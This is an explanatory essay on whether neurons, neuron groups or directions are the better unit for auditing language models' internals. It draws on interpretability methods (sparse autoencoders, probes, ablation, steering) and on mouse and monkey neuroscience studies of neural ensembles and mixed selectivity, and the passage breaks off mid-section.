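# Neurons, groups of neurons or directions as the unit for auditing AI models

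## Neurons, neuron groups and directions as units for an audit

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its behaviour comes from training, which produces billions of numbers, called weights, with no record of what each one is for. Auditing a model from the inside means examining its activations, the values the network computes as it runs, as well as its answers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. It may refuse because it has represented the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a demographic group that often comes up in toxic text. The answer is the same in both cases, but only a model that refuses for the first reason is likely to refuse the right requests elsewhere.

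*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the work of interpreting a network into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Researchers don't agree on what the parts should be. In a language model, the candidates are single neurons, groups of neurons and directions. Early researchers chose single neurons, much as the "neuron doctrine" in neuroscience treats the individual nerve cell as the unit of the nervous system. Many neuroscientists now prefer the ensemble, a set of nerve cells that repeatedly fire together.

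### How an MLP layer reads and writes

Current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token position. Every layer adds its output to that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that layers read from and write to, but that does no processing itself. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately.

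In the simplest kind of MLP layer, each neuron has two fixed vectors, a read vector k and a write vector v. The layer takes the residual stream x at one position, multiplies it entry by entry with the neuron's read vector, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function φ. The result is the neuron's activation. Leaving out constant terms:

aᵢ = φ(kᵢ · x)

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

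A common choice for φ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. So a neuron measures how well x matches its read vector and adds that much of its write vector to the residual stream. The write vector itself is the same for every text. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) likens this to a memory, and conjectures that the read vector captures a pattern in the text while the write vector represents the tokens likely to follow it. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

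Models of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families use a gated version, in which each neuron has two read vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write its activation as a = σ(g)u, where g and u are the two readings of x and σ is again a nonlinear function. When the activation is large, it is close to the plain product gu, and

gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²]

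The neuron's activation is therefore strongly positive when x lies along the sum of its read vectors and strongly negative when x lies along their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski count each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. An auditor who lists the texts with the largest activations regardless of sign will mix the two units and may think the neuron is harder to interpret than it is.

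### Why the neuron axes are special

Rotating the residual stream replaces every vector x with Rx, where R is a rotation matrix. A layer that read x with weights W can read Rx with WRᵀ and get the same result, because WRᵀRx = Wx. If every layer's write vectors also rotate by R, the model's behavior doesn't change, although each coordinate of the residual stream now holds something different. *ARO* (2026) describes this symmetry as exact for transformers with RMSNorm, a common step that rescales a vector by its overall size, as long as the embeddings, all the layers and the output head share one rotation. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect an individual coordinate of the residual stream to mean something.

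The same trick fails inside the MLP layer, because φ acts on each neuron separately. Take two neurons whose inputs to ReLU are 3 and −3. ReLU gives (3, 0). If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees first, we get (4.24, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating back gives (3, −3) instead of (3, 0), so the rotated layer computes a different function. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis, and reserves the word "neuron" for them. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of any activation vector, including the output of an MLP layer, where the argument from ReLU no longer holds. The relevant sense here is the narrower one, a hidden unit of an MLP layer measured after the nonlinearity. Even in this sense, a privileged basis means only that there is some reason for training to line up meanings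 with neurons, and it may not have done so.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, however, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 residual coordinates took extreme values in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Yet when they rotated a version of the model with normalization unaffected by rotation, its loss (its error in predicting text) hardly changed. They suspected that the extreme values came from Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports that small models trained with plain gradient descent lack these special coordinates. The coordinates look like a by-product of training rather than units for an auditor to read.

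### Three units and one formula

Write the activations of a layer as a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ). A direction is a list of weights w of the same length, fixed once and for all, and its reading is the weighted sum

w · a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

A neuron is a direction in the space of neuron activations with one nonzero weight, and a neuron group with fixed weights is a direction with a few nonzero weights. Directions also exist in the residual stream, where a neuron appears only through the vector k it reads along and the vector v it writes along.

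The units differ in substance on four points, most plainly in sparsity. An auditor can look up five neurons and see what each does, but can't check a direction with weight on thousands of neurons this way. Sparsity also determines how large the search is. Mueller and colleagues point out that neurons can be tried one after another, that n neurons form 2ⁿ possible sets, and that there are infinitely many directions. For a layer of 512 neurons, the number of sets has 155 digits. The weights of a general direction are also not in the model, so somebody has to choose or learn them.

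If a behaviour depends on two neurons being active together, a neuron group with a rule attached can capture it, but no single direction with a cut-off can. Suppose a rule for three neurons requires the first two to both be above 2. The activations (3, 3, 0) pass, while (6, 0, 0) and (0, 6, 0) fail. Along the direction (1, 1, 0), all three give a reading of 6, so no cut-off separates them. Another direction wouldn't help, because (3, 3, 0) lies halfway between the other two. Its reading along any direction is therefore the average of theirs and can never exceed both.

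A neuron group can include neurons from several layers, such as 3, 11 and 20, whereas a direction is normally defined in the activations at one place in the network. A direction could be defined over the combined activations of all layers, but changing it would no longer be a single intervention, because a change in layer 3 alters what layers 11 and 20 compute.

Lastly, the units differ in how well they can be reused across inputs. A method that finds the neurons behind one answer may find quite different ones for the next prompt, and a list that holds for one prompt describes only how the model handled that prompt. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) groups neurons that matter together on many prompts, so reuse is part of its definition. A direction has the same weights on every input by construction, but that alone does not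 guarantee that its reading means the same thing each time.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

If every neuron stood for one thing, most auditors would use neurons and be done. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. (How common such neurons are, and how bad, is in dispute.)

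The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as "written in French". Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Place their directions at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

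When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the network holds the vector (1, 0). The vector's reading is 1 along w₁ and −0.5 along each of the other two directions. Those two false readings are interference, caused by the features sharing space. ReLU sets negative readings to zero, which leaves the correct answer, (1, 0, 0). Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that recovery is then exact for any single active feature at any positive strength.

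Errors appear when features are active together. With features 1 and 2 both at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the threshold picks out the right two features but at half their strength. With all three at strength 1, the vectors cancel to (0, 0), and no decoder can distinguish this from the case where nothing is active. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Elhage, Hume and colleagues observed this in toy networks they trained. Given five features and two dimensions, a network kept only the two most important features when features were often active, and represented more of them as they became rarer. Superposition also mixes features within individual coordinates. In the triangle, the first coordinate responds to all three features and the second to two of them.

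Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however, and the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* criticizes researchers for often treating the two as the same. Shi and colleagues give the simplest counterexample, in which two features are stored along perpendicular directions and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back separates the features perfectly.

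Bricken and colleagues found that training can favour a mixed neuron even without superposition. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can give the correct token full probability in A but must split its probability equally among three tokens in the other situations, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69.

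Some of the apparent mixing may also come from how researchers label what neurons respond to. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) examines how far neurons that respond to both lenders and riversides are simply responding to the word "bank". In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, the same word with different meanings produced more overlap than different words with the same meaning.

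The right units for an audit depend on whether the features are only rotated away from the neurons or are in superposition. If they are only rotated, there is a better set of axes that is no larger than the set of neurons. In superposition, there are more features than neurons, so the auditor needs a list with more directions than there are neurons.

### Ways to find a unit and ways to test it

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is an attempt to learn such a list. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a constant plus a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, each multiplied by its own strength. It is trained to reproduce the original vector while keeping the strengths small, which drives most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. *Scaling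 Monosemanticity* (2026) treats the SAE's ability to find directions that no one thought to specify as its main value.

A probe starts with a property the investigator has chosen. The investigator collects texts with and without that property, such as true and false statements, and trains a simple classifier to tell them apart from the model's activations. A linear probe is a direction with a cut-off. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the model may not use it. A linear probe can also do poorly when the information is present. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rare features stored at opposite ends of a single axis, where a linear readout can never explain more than half the variation in either feature, but a readout with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

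Ablation tests whether a model uses a unit to produce a behaviour. The investigator replaces the unit's activation with zero, or with its average over many texts, and observes how the behaviour changes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) prefer the average for their main results in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, because zero may put the network in a state that ordinary text never produces. To zero-ablate a direction w of length 1, the investigator subtracts the activation vector a's component along w, which leaves a − (w · a)w.

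Removing a unit tests whether it is necessary. Keeping it and ablating everything else tests whether it is sufficient. Arora and colleagues score both on one scale:

(score after ablation − score with everything ablated) / (score of the intact model − score with everything ablated)

Suppose the intact model scores the right verb 4 points higher than the wrong one, and the fully ablated model scores them equally. If keeping only the chosen neurons preserves a gap of 3.6 points, their "faithfulness" is 0.9. If removing only those neurons leaves a gap of 0.4 points, their "completeness" is 0.1, and the ideal completeness is, confusingly, 0.

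Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way. This is a direct test, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that the strength of its effect varies with the concept, the wording of the prompt and the layer. An auditor also cannot assume that a good probe will steer well. Sadeghi (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for detecting the concept was not the best for changing it.

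### What an auditor needs from a unit

These tools produce very different kinds of evidence, and a unit can do well on one kind and badly on another. An auditor has to test whether the unit can be interpreted, whether it causes the behaviour, whether the audit misses little by using it, whether it survives further training, and whether using it fits the audit's budget.

A unit is readable if an auditor can describe the inputs that activate it and the description stays accurate on varied text. Looking only at the strongest activations can make a unit seem easier to interpret than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the top activations of neurons were about as easy to interpret as those of learned directions, but that neurons were harder to interpret than directions once the sample included weaker activations.

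Ablation and steering test whether the unit causes the behaviour, and the effect should fit the unit's description. If a unit becomes active on harmful requests but removing it leaves every refusal in place, it tracks harm but may not produce refusals. It could still contribute to them, because networks can compensate for a missing component. Mueller and colleagues cite cases in which other attention heads took over after researchers ablated one.

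The amount that a unit or set of units leaves unexplained matters more in an audit than in most science, because that part may contain an unwanted computation. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of an SAE with 16 million entries, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. They also report that SAEs trained on general text had no good entry for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on text formatted as chat did.

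Developers keep training their models after an audit, so one test of a unit is whether an auditor can still use it afterwards. A neuron keeps its place in the network through fine-tuning, so the auditor can find it again, though its function may have changed. A learned direction was fitted to the old activations and may not fit the new ones. Arora and colleagues give the extra computation needed to apply learned dictionaries throughout training as one reason to prefer neurons.

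Finally, the computation and data needed depend on the unit and the method. Neurons are already part of the model, so identifying them takes no extra training. Ablating them one at a time takes one run of the model per neuron, but Mueller and colleagues describe gradient-based approximations that score all of them in about one forward and one backward pass, with some loss of accuracy. Using an SAE means training another network for every layer of interest, usually with more parameters than the layer itself. A linear probe takes little computation to train, but it needs labelled examples, which an auditor does not have when looking for a planted behaviour that nobody has described.

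## Recalling an ensemble in mouse visual cortex by stimulating a few cells

Neuroscientists were arguing about the right unit of analysis decades before language models existed. For much of the twentieth century they recorded with fine electrodes, often from one cell at a time, which made the single cell the natural unit. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* (Papaioannou and Medini, 2022) recounts how David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used electrodes in anaesthetised cats to work out the organisation of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Many V1 cells respond best to an edge or stripe at one orientation, but describing each one only as a detector for that orientation may be incomplete.

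*Conceptual framework for neuronal ensemble identification and manipulation related to behavior* (Carrillo-Reid and Calderon, 2022) traces the rival view to Rafael Lorente de Nó, who proposed that groups of neurons with recurrent activity could be the basic module of the brain's computations. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that such groups might form when cells repeatedly fire together, which strengthens their connections. He called such a group a cell assembly.

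Experimenters can test Hebb's idea by activating a few cells in an assembly. If the assembly's cells excite one another strongly enough, the rest should become active too, which is called pattern completion. Unconnected cells that merely respond to the same stimulus would not show this effect.

### Pattern completion in six units

John Hopfield's network model of 1982 shows how completion can work. Take six units, each either on (+1) or off (−1), and store the pattern ξ = (+,+,+,−,−,−). Following Hebb, the connection between two different units is the product of their stored values, divided here by 6:

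wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ / 6

Units that share a state in the pattern support each other with a weight of +1/6, and units in opposite states oppose each other with −1/6. Now switch on the first two units and set the other four to 0, so that they are neither on nor off. Each of the four adds up what it receives from the two active units:

unit 3: 1/6 + 1/6 = +1/3

units 4, 5 and 6: −1/6 − 1/6 = −1/3

Each unit's input has the same sign as its stored value, so if each unit takes the sign of its input, the whole pattern returns in one step. The pattern is then stable, because each unit receives an input of size 5/6 with the same sign as its current value.

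A single active unit would also send inputs with the right signs, but only at strength 1/6. Suppose a unit changes state only when its input is larger than 1/4 in magnitude. Then two active units are enough to recall the whole pattern, but one has no effect. Activating the wrong units, such as 4 and 5, sends −1/3 to the first three and switches them off. Both effects have rough counterparts in mice.

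### Reading and activating chosen cells

To test for completion in a brain, an experimenter has to record many cells, decide which of them belong together, and then activate a few without activating their neighbours. Holographic optogenetics makes this possible. The cells carry two added proteins. One is a calcium indicator, which glows more brightly when the cell fires, and the other is an opsin, a channel that makes the cell fire when light reaches it.

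One laser reads the indicator and another, at a different wavelength, drives the opsin. Both rely on two-photon absorption, in which a molecule absorbs two low-energy photons at almost the same moment. This happens only where the beam is focused, so the light acts on a small spot deep in the tissue. A spatial light modulator, a liquid-crystal device, shapes the second beam into a hologram with a separate spot on each target. According to *Technical development of two-photon optogenetic stimulation and its potential application*, this lets researchers stimulate several chosen cells at once. Recording with the indicator is slower than with an electrode. Carrillo-Reid and Calderon note that experiments of this type have worked with bursts of firing rather than the timing of single spikes.

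Carrillo-Reid, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Imprinting and recalling cortical ensembles*, used the technique to create an ensemble. They repeatedly activated a group of V1 cells in awake mice. The group then began to fire together spontaneously and still did so the next day. Stimulating a single cell could then recall the ensemble. This was close to what Hebb had described, but the ensemble was artificial, and nothing had yet shown that ensembles affect an animal's behavior.

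### Two cells and a visual task

In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles*, Carrillo-Reid, Han and colleagues (2019) showed thirsty mice drifting stripes on a screen. The mice earned water by licking when the stripes had one orientation (the Go signal) and had to hold back when the stripes were at right angles to it (the No-Go signal). The researchers scored performance as the rate of correct licks minus the rate of false licks.

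The researchers recorded which cells were active in each video frame, about 200 milliseconds long, as a list of ones and zeros. They measured how similar the lists were and used singular value decomposition, a way of splitting a matrix into recurring patterns, to find ensembles, or groups of cells that were repeatedly active together. The Go ensemble had about 14 cells and appeared on 88% of Go trials. The researchers then used a statistical model to pick out the cells whose activity best predicted that of the rest, as candidates for triggering the whole ensemble.

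The team first tried to disrupt the Go ensemble. While six mice watched the Go signal, a laser activated 6 to 13 cells, most of them outside the ensemble. The number of active Go cells fell from 6.3 to 1.3, and the mice's score fell from 82% to 67%. The first three units in the Hopfield example switch off in much the same way.

Next the researchers made the stripes faint, so that the mice did worse, and stimulated two of the predicted trigger cells. The number of active Go cells on correct trials rose from 4.2 to 9.7, and the score rose from 58% to 83%. Stimulating other members of the same ensemble left the number of active cells almost unchanged, at 4.7. This suggests that the extra activity did not come simply from shining light on cells that prefer the Go stripes.

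Finally, they stimulated two trigger cells while the screen showed no stripes. The full ensemble came back on only about 5% of trials. On those trials the mice scored 71%, compared with 18% when only part of the ensemble came back.

Carrillo-Reid and colleagues conclude that ensembles can be necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, but their evidence for necessity is weaker than this suggests. They never silenced the ensemble by itself. They disrupted it by activating other cells, and that activity may itself have confused the mouse. During the disruption, the Go ensemble appeared reliably on just 4% of trials, yet the mice still scored 67%. On those trials, the mice must have relied on something other than, or in addition to, the 14 cells the researchers had identified.

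The evidence for sufficiency has a different gap. The experimenters decided when to fire the laser, but not on which trials the ensemble would return. Something else, such as a moment of high excitability in the cortex, could have made both full recall and licking more likely. Baker and Gong (2023), in *Identifying properties of pattern completion neurons in a computational model*, give a reason to take this seriously. They simulated 4,000 neurons of mouse V1 and stimulated 30 random pairs within an ensemble, 800 times each. The average recall rate was just under 5%, and recall was likelier when the ensemble's cells were already close to firing. Stimulating five cells recalled ensembles reliably. (The match with the mouse figure is looser than it looks, because Carrillo-Reid and colleagues had selected their pairs for influence.)

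### How few cells a mouse can use

In the same summer, Marshel, Kim and colleagues, in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, asked how many cells must be stimulated for a mouse to behave as if it had seen something. They chose cells by what the cells responded to, rather than by which ones fired together. One group preferred vertical stripes and another preferred horizontal stripes. In trained mice, each group had about 40 cells. For comparison, they also selected random groups of the same size.

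The researchers first used four mice that had not been trained on any task. They trained a classifier to tell vertical from horizontal stripes using only cells that the laser had never stimulated and that lay away from every target. They then used the laser to activate one of the groups while no stripes were on the screen. When the group was tuned to an orientation, the classifier's output usually matched that orientation, so the activity had spread to other cells in a form the classifier could recognise. When they stimulated random groups, the classifier did no better than it did without stimulation.

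Seven other mice learned to lick for one orientation and hold back for the other. One could tell the two tuned groups apart in its first session with laser stimulation alone. The other six could do so after sessions that paired the laser with faint stripes. Over 112 later sessions, five mice were right on 89% of laser trials and 91% of trials with real stripes.

Marshel and colleagues varied the number of stimulated cells and found that performance levelled off at around 20. Fewer were enough in layer 5, a deeper layer with many output cells. The two most sensitive mice could distinguish groups of two cells, although each result rests on about two dozen trials. No mouse could distinguish single cells. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, Dalgleish, Russell and colleagues put the lower bound for detection at about 14 cells in the part of the mouse cortex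 that handles the whiskers.

These figures count the cells that the laser activated, not all the cells that took part. Carrillo-Reid and colleagues use the same distinction to reinterpret older reports that stimulating one neuron can make an animal move. They think the stimulation may have caused movement by recalling an ensemble.

### A bar that is not there

*Recurrent pattern completion drives the neocortical representation of sensory inference* (Shin, Ogando and colleagues, 2025) bears on whether the brain uses this kind of recall. The paper looks at illusory contours, the edges people see where none exist. The best-known example is the Kanizsa triangle, a white triangle that seems to lie on top of three black discs.

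Shin and colleagues made two images in which four shapes suggest a bar. They then swapped the halves of these images to make two more, with the same shapes but no bar. About 4% of the V1 cells they imaged in layer 2/3, near the surface, responded to one of the bar images and to neither of the swapped ones. The researchers call these cells IC-encoders. Other cells, the segment responders, responded to the individual shapes wherever they appeared.

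A decoder trained on the four images tended to classify a real bar as the matching illusory one, which indicates that V1 responds similarly to both. This tendency disappeared when the researchers set the IC-encoders to zero in the decoder's input, though these were only about 30 of nearly 2,000 cells. Setting the segment responders to zero did not remove it. This resembles an ablation, but it removes the cells from the decoder's input and not from the brain. As with any probe, the decoder may rely on information that the mouse does not use.

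The laser experiment tests causation more directly. In four mice, Shin and colleagues activated an average of 18 IC-encoders with no image on the screen. They then tried to identify the corresponding image from the activity of cells more than 50 micrometres away from every target. Median accuracy was 37%, against 25% for guessing among four images. When they stimulated segment responders instead, it was 23%, no better than chance. The same kind of decoder averaged 48% on real images and 40% on IC-encoder stimulation, so the stimulation imitated real images fairly well.

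The paper also reports the opposite pattern in higher visual areas, where V1 segment responders had an effect and IC-encoders did not. But the medians were almost identical, 27.8% and 27.5%, and the researchers tested twice as many groups of segment responders as of IC-encoders. This is weak evidence that the two types of cell have different roles. The evidence for completion within V1 is stronger, though the researchers measured neural activity and not whether the mice saw a bar.

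### From recall to a functional unit

These results don't settle whether the ensemble is *the* unit, partly because researchers have to define an ensemble before they can stimulate it, and they define it in different ways. Carrillo-Reid and Calderon list nine families of algorithm for identifying ensembles. When they wrote, a method that did best in one comparison had never guided an experiment on behaviour. The first step is deciding when a cell counts as active, which needs a threshold, and a low threshold produces spurious correlations. Baker and Gong set the number of clusters in their simulation so that a typical ensemble would have about 40 cells. In *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions*, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell pushing from pulling. The classifier's weights define a direction in neural activity, and the researchers used the cells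 with the largest weights as their ensembles.

Carrillo-Reid and Calderon answer that the best evidence for an ensemble is causal: reactivating it produces the learned behaviour, and activating other groups does not. But stimulation can also create the unit it is supposed to reveal. Three of Marshel and colleagues' seven mice eventually learned to distinguish the random groups, which had meant nothing at the start. What saves the experiment is a further control. When the researchers chose new tuned groups that they had never stimulated, the mice responded correctly to those as well, but they could not transfer what they had learned to new random groups. So the tuned cells did share something before the laser arrived. (In the trained mice the laser also activated tuned cells more successfully than random ones, which may explain part of the gap.)

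The recordings are also small samples. In *Probing inter-areal computations with a two-photon holographic mesoscope*, Abdeladim, Jagadisan and colleagues (2026) say that earlier experiments combining recording and stimulation covered less than 1 to 2 square millimetres of brain. An ensemble of 14 cells may therefore be only the part of a much larger group that lay within the microscope's field of view. Their instrument images an area up to 5 millimetres on each side. They used it to stimulate 3 to 20 cells in one visual area, and could tell from activity in other areas which of two patterns they had used with 65% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. Stimulation can also activate cells next to the target, because the effective spot was 23 to 38 micrometres wide and 35 to 77 deep, depending on conditions.

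However, stimulating similar cells can also suppress the pattern they belong to. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* (Ogando, Abdeladim and colleagues, 2025) describes stimulating over 1,000 groups of V1 cells in 15 mice, with the cells in each group preferring the same orientation. Stimulating 10 to 100 cells pushed the surrounding activity towards that orientation, while stimulating only one or two pushed it away.

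The proposed explanation involves somatostatin cells, a class of inhibitory neuron. Excitatory cells mainly drive somatostatin cells with the same preferred orientation, which then suppress excitatory cells with that orientation. When few cells are active, this inhibition outweighs the direct excitation. Even stimulating the large groups made nearby excitatory cells less active on average. The stimulated cells' orientation stood out only because cells with the opposite preference were suppressed more. This is a weaker form of completion than in Hopfield's network, where the missing members switch on.

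Carrillo-Reid and colleagues recalled a Go ensemble by stimulating two cells, but under favorable conditions. Their mice had trained on the stripes for days, the two cells were chosen for their influence, and a faint image was already driving the ensemble. Without the image, recall usually failed. The effect of stimulating a single cell is even less settled. *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex* reports that stimulating one V1 cell in awake mice produced rapid, widespread excitation nearby.

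The last objection bears most directly on the choice between groups and directions. If the units in the six-unit network may also connect to themselves, the inputs to all six, for any state s, are

(ξ · s / 6) ξ

The network reads its state along the direction ξ and writes the result back along ξ. When the first two units are on, the reading is 2 and the result is ξ/3, as before. "The ensemble completes itself" and "activity grows along a direction" therefore describe the same event. The mouse data can be described in a similar way. In the untrained mice of Marshel and colleagues, two directions captured 76% of the variance in the responses to stripes, and activating a tuned group moved the other cells' activity along much the same path as the stripes did.

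Telling the descriptions apart requires two groups of cells that give the same reading along a direction but have different effects. Shin and colleagues came close to this. When they included the stimulated cells in the decoder's input, activating either IC-encoders or segment responders produced activity that the decoder matched to the right illusory image, but only the IC-encoders spread that pattern to the other cells in V1. The effect therefore depended on which cells were active, in a way the decoder's directions could not capture. These experiments do not rule out that the decoder found the wrong directions, and that the connections amplify some other direction on which IC-encoders carry more weight. If so, reading a pattern and producing it can take different directions, as Sadeghi found in language models.

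### What carries over to a transformer

The mechanism does not carry over directly to MLP neurons. V1 cells excite one another within a layer, but the neurons in an MLP layer all read the same residual stream vector at the same time, so switching one on does not affect the others in that layer at that position. If twenty of them are active together, it is because their read vectors match the same input, and an auditor should not infer that they excite one another.

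Completion would have to run through later layers. Suppose neuron i in layer 3 has activation aᵢ and write vector vᵢ, and neuron j in layer 11 has read vector kⱼ. Leaving aside normalization and everything the layers in between do, neuron i adds

aᵢ (kⱼ · vᵢ)

to the input of neuron j. The product kⱼ · vᵢ plays the part of the Hopfield weight, but it works in only one direction. An early neuron can help to activate a later one, and at the same token position the later one cannot return the favour. Attention can carry the effect to later positions, again only into later layers. A full loop needs the model to generate a token and read it back as input, so that late neurons can influence early ones on the next step. (Shin and colleagues cite a related limit in image networks, where purely feedforward models failed to register illusory contours until researchers added recurrent connections.)

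The same causal test can be used on AI models. An auditor who suspects that neurons in layers 3, 11 and 20 form a group can raise the activation of the one in layer 3 on a neutral prompt and see whether the others follow and the behaviour appears. As in the mouse experiments, the auditor should compare the result with random neurons from the same layer, leave the stimulated neurons out of the readout, vary how many are active, and try the test on prompts that weren't used to choose the group. A failure would not rule out the group, since its members may each contribute to the output without activating one another.

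The test is easier in a model in several ways. The auditor can record every neuron, so the group doesn't have to be a sample of a larger one, and the model doesn't learn from repeated interventions as long as its weights stay fixed. The auditor can also silence exactly the members of a group without activating anything else, which the Go ensemble experiment did not do. If the behaviour survives, as much of the mice's performance did, other neurons must be able to produce it, and the auditor has to keep looking for them.

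## Neurons with mixed responses in monkey prefrontal cortex

The researchers who stimulated mouse visual cortex could choose many of their cells by a simple label, such as "prefers vertical stripes". Such labels work less well in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports planning and decisions. A cell there may respond to one object during one task and to a different object during another. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) call this mixed selectivity and write that these cells behave as if they belonged to different ensembles in different contexts. They suggest that a brain needs such cells to learn many tasks. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells, so if each cell could do only one job, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks.

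Neuroscientists long ignored neurons with mixed responses. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, a statement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Stefano Fusi says that neuroscientists spent decades studying one neuron at a time and discarding those they couldn't understand. The alternative is to look for a population code, in which many neurons carry the information jointly.

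### A memory task with 24 conditions

Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings of 237 cells from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw two of four objects, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. In the recognition task it then saw a second sequence and reported whether this matched the first. In the recall task it saw three objects together and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. Four objects make 12 ordered pairs, so the two tasks gave 24 conditions.

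A cell has simple selectivity for the task if its average response differs between recognition and recall. Rigotti and colleagues removed this selectivity by altering each cell's recorded responses until its average was the same in both tasks, but kept the differences between particular combinations of task and objects. With enough cells, a decoder could still identify which task the monkey was doing. The same held for the identity of each object.

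Two imaginary cells show how this is possible. One fires for object A in either task. The other fires for A during recall and for B during recognition. Each cell fires for one of the two objects per task, so its average activity is the same in both tasks. But the task can be read from the two cells together, because both or neither fire during recall and exactly one fires during recognition.

No single direction separates the two tasks in such cells. If every cell has the same average in both tasks, then every weighted sum of cells does too, so no cut-off on such a sum can place all the recall conditions on one side and all the recognition conditions on the other. A decoder has to combine several weighted sums, for instance by first identifying which of the 24 conditions the monkey is in.

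### Reading "exactly one" with a third cell

Call the activity of the two cells a and b, each either 0 or 1. To detect "exactly one" with a weighted sum and a cut-off c, each cell's weight must exceed c, and c can't be negative, because the sum is 0 when neither cell fires. But then the sum exceeds c when both fire as well, which is the wrong answer. Now add a third cell that fires only when both a and b are present, so that its activity is the product ab. The weighted sum

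a + b − 2ab

is 0 when neither is present, 1 when only one is, and 0 again when both are. The useful quantity is a direction across the three cells, with weights 1, 1 and −2. An investigator who studied the third cell alone would find a detector for "both" and have no reason to connect it with "exactly one".

Mixing helps only if it is nonlinear. A cell that responds as 2a + b also has mixed selectivity, but a decoder could already form that weighted sum from the first two cells.

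Rigotti and colleagues measured this benefit as dimensionality, the number of independent directions that the average responses to the conditions span. In their experiment, cells that only add up separate responses to the first object, the second object and the task can span at most 8 dimensions: three for each object, one for the task and one for a constant level. With nonlinear mixing, cells can span up to 24, one per condition, and a linear decoder could split the conditions into two sets in any of 2²⁴ ways, about 16.8 million. The recorded activity came close to 24 dimensions when the monkeys answered correctly.

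When the monkeys made errors, the dimensionality of the neural responses collapsed, although a decoder could still identify the objects. Rigotti and colleagues traced this collapse to the nonlinear part of the responses. This suggests that the monkeys still had the objects in memory but lacked the combinations they needed to answer.

A mouse study of navigation supports the same conclusion. The mice had to turn left or right depending on whether two cues matched, which is an "exactly one" problem. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports that cells in the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in navigation, carried 86% less information about this combination on error trials. The mice completed those trials at a similar pace, so they had probably not just stopped paying attention. Both results are correlations, however, and an earlier failure elsewhere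 in the brain could have caused the weaker signal as well as the mistake.

### Separating conditions and generalising to new ones

High dimensionality has a cost. Suppose the third cell fires with strength h when both a and b are present. The four conditions are then the points

(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, h)

If h is 0, they form a flat square, and no direction separates "exactly one" from the rest. As h grows, the gap between the two sets widens from 0.24 at h = 0.5 to 0.58 at h = 2, so the decoder can tolerate more noise.

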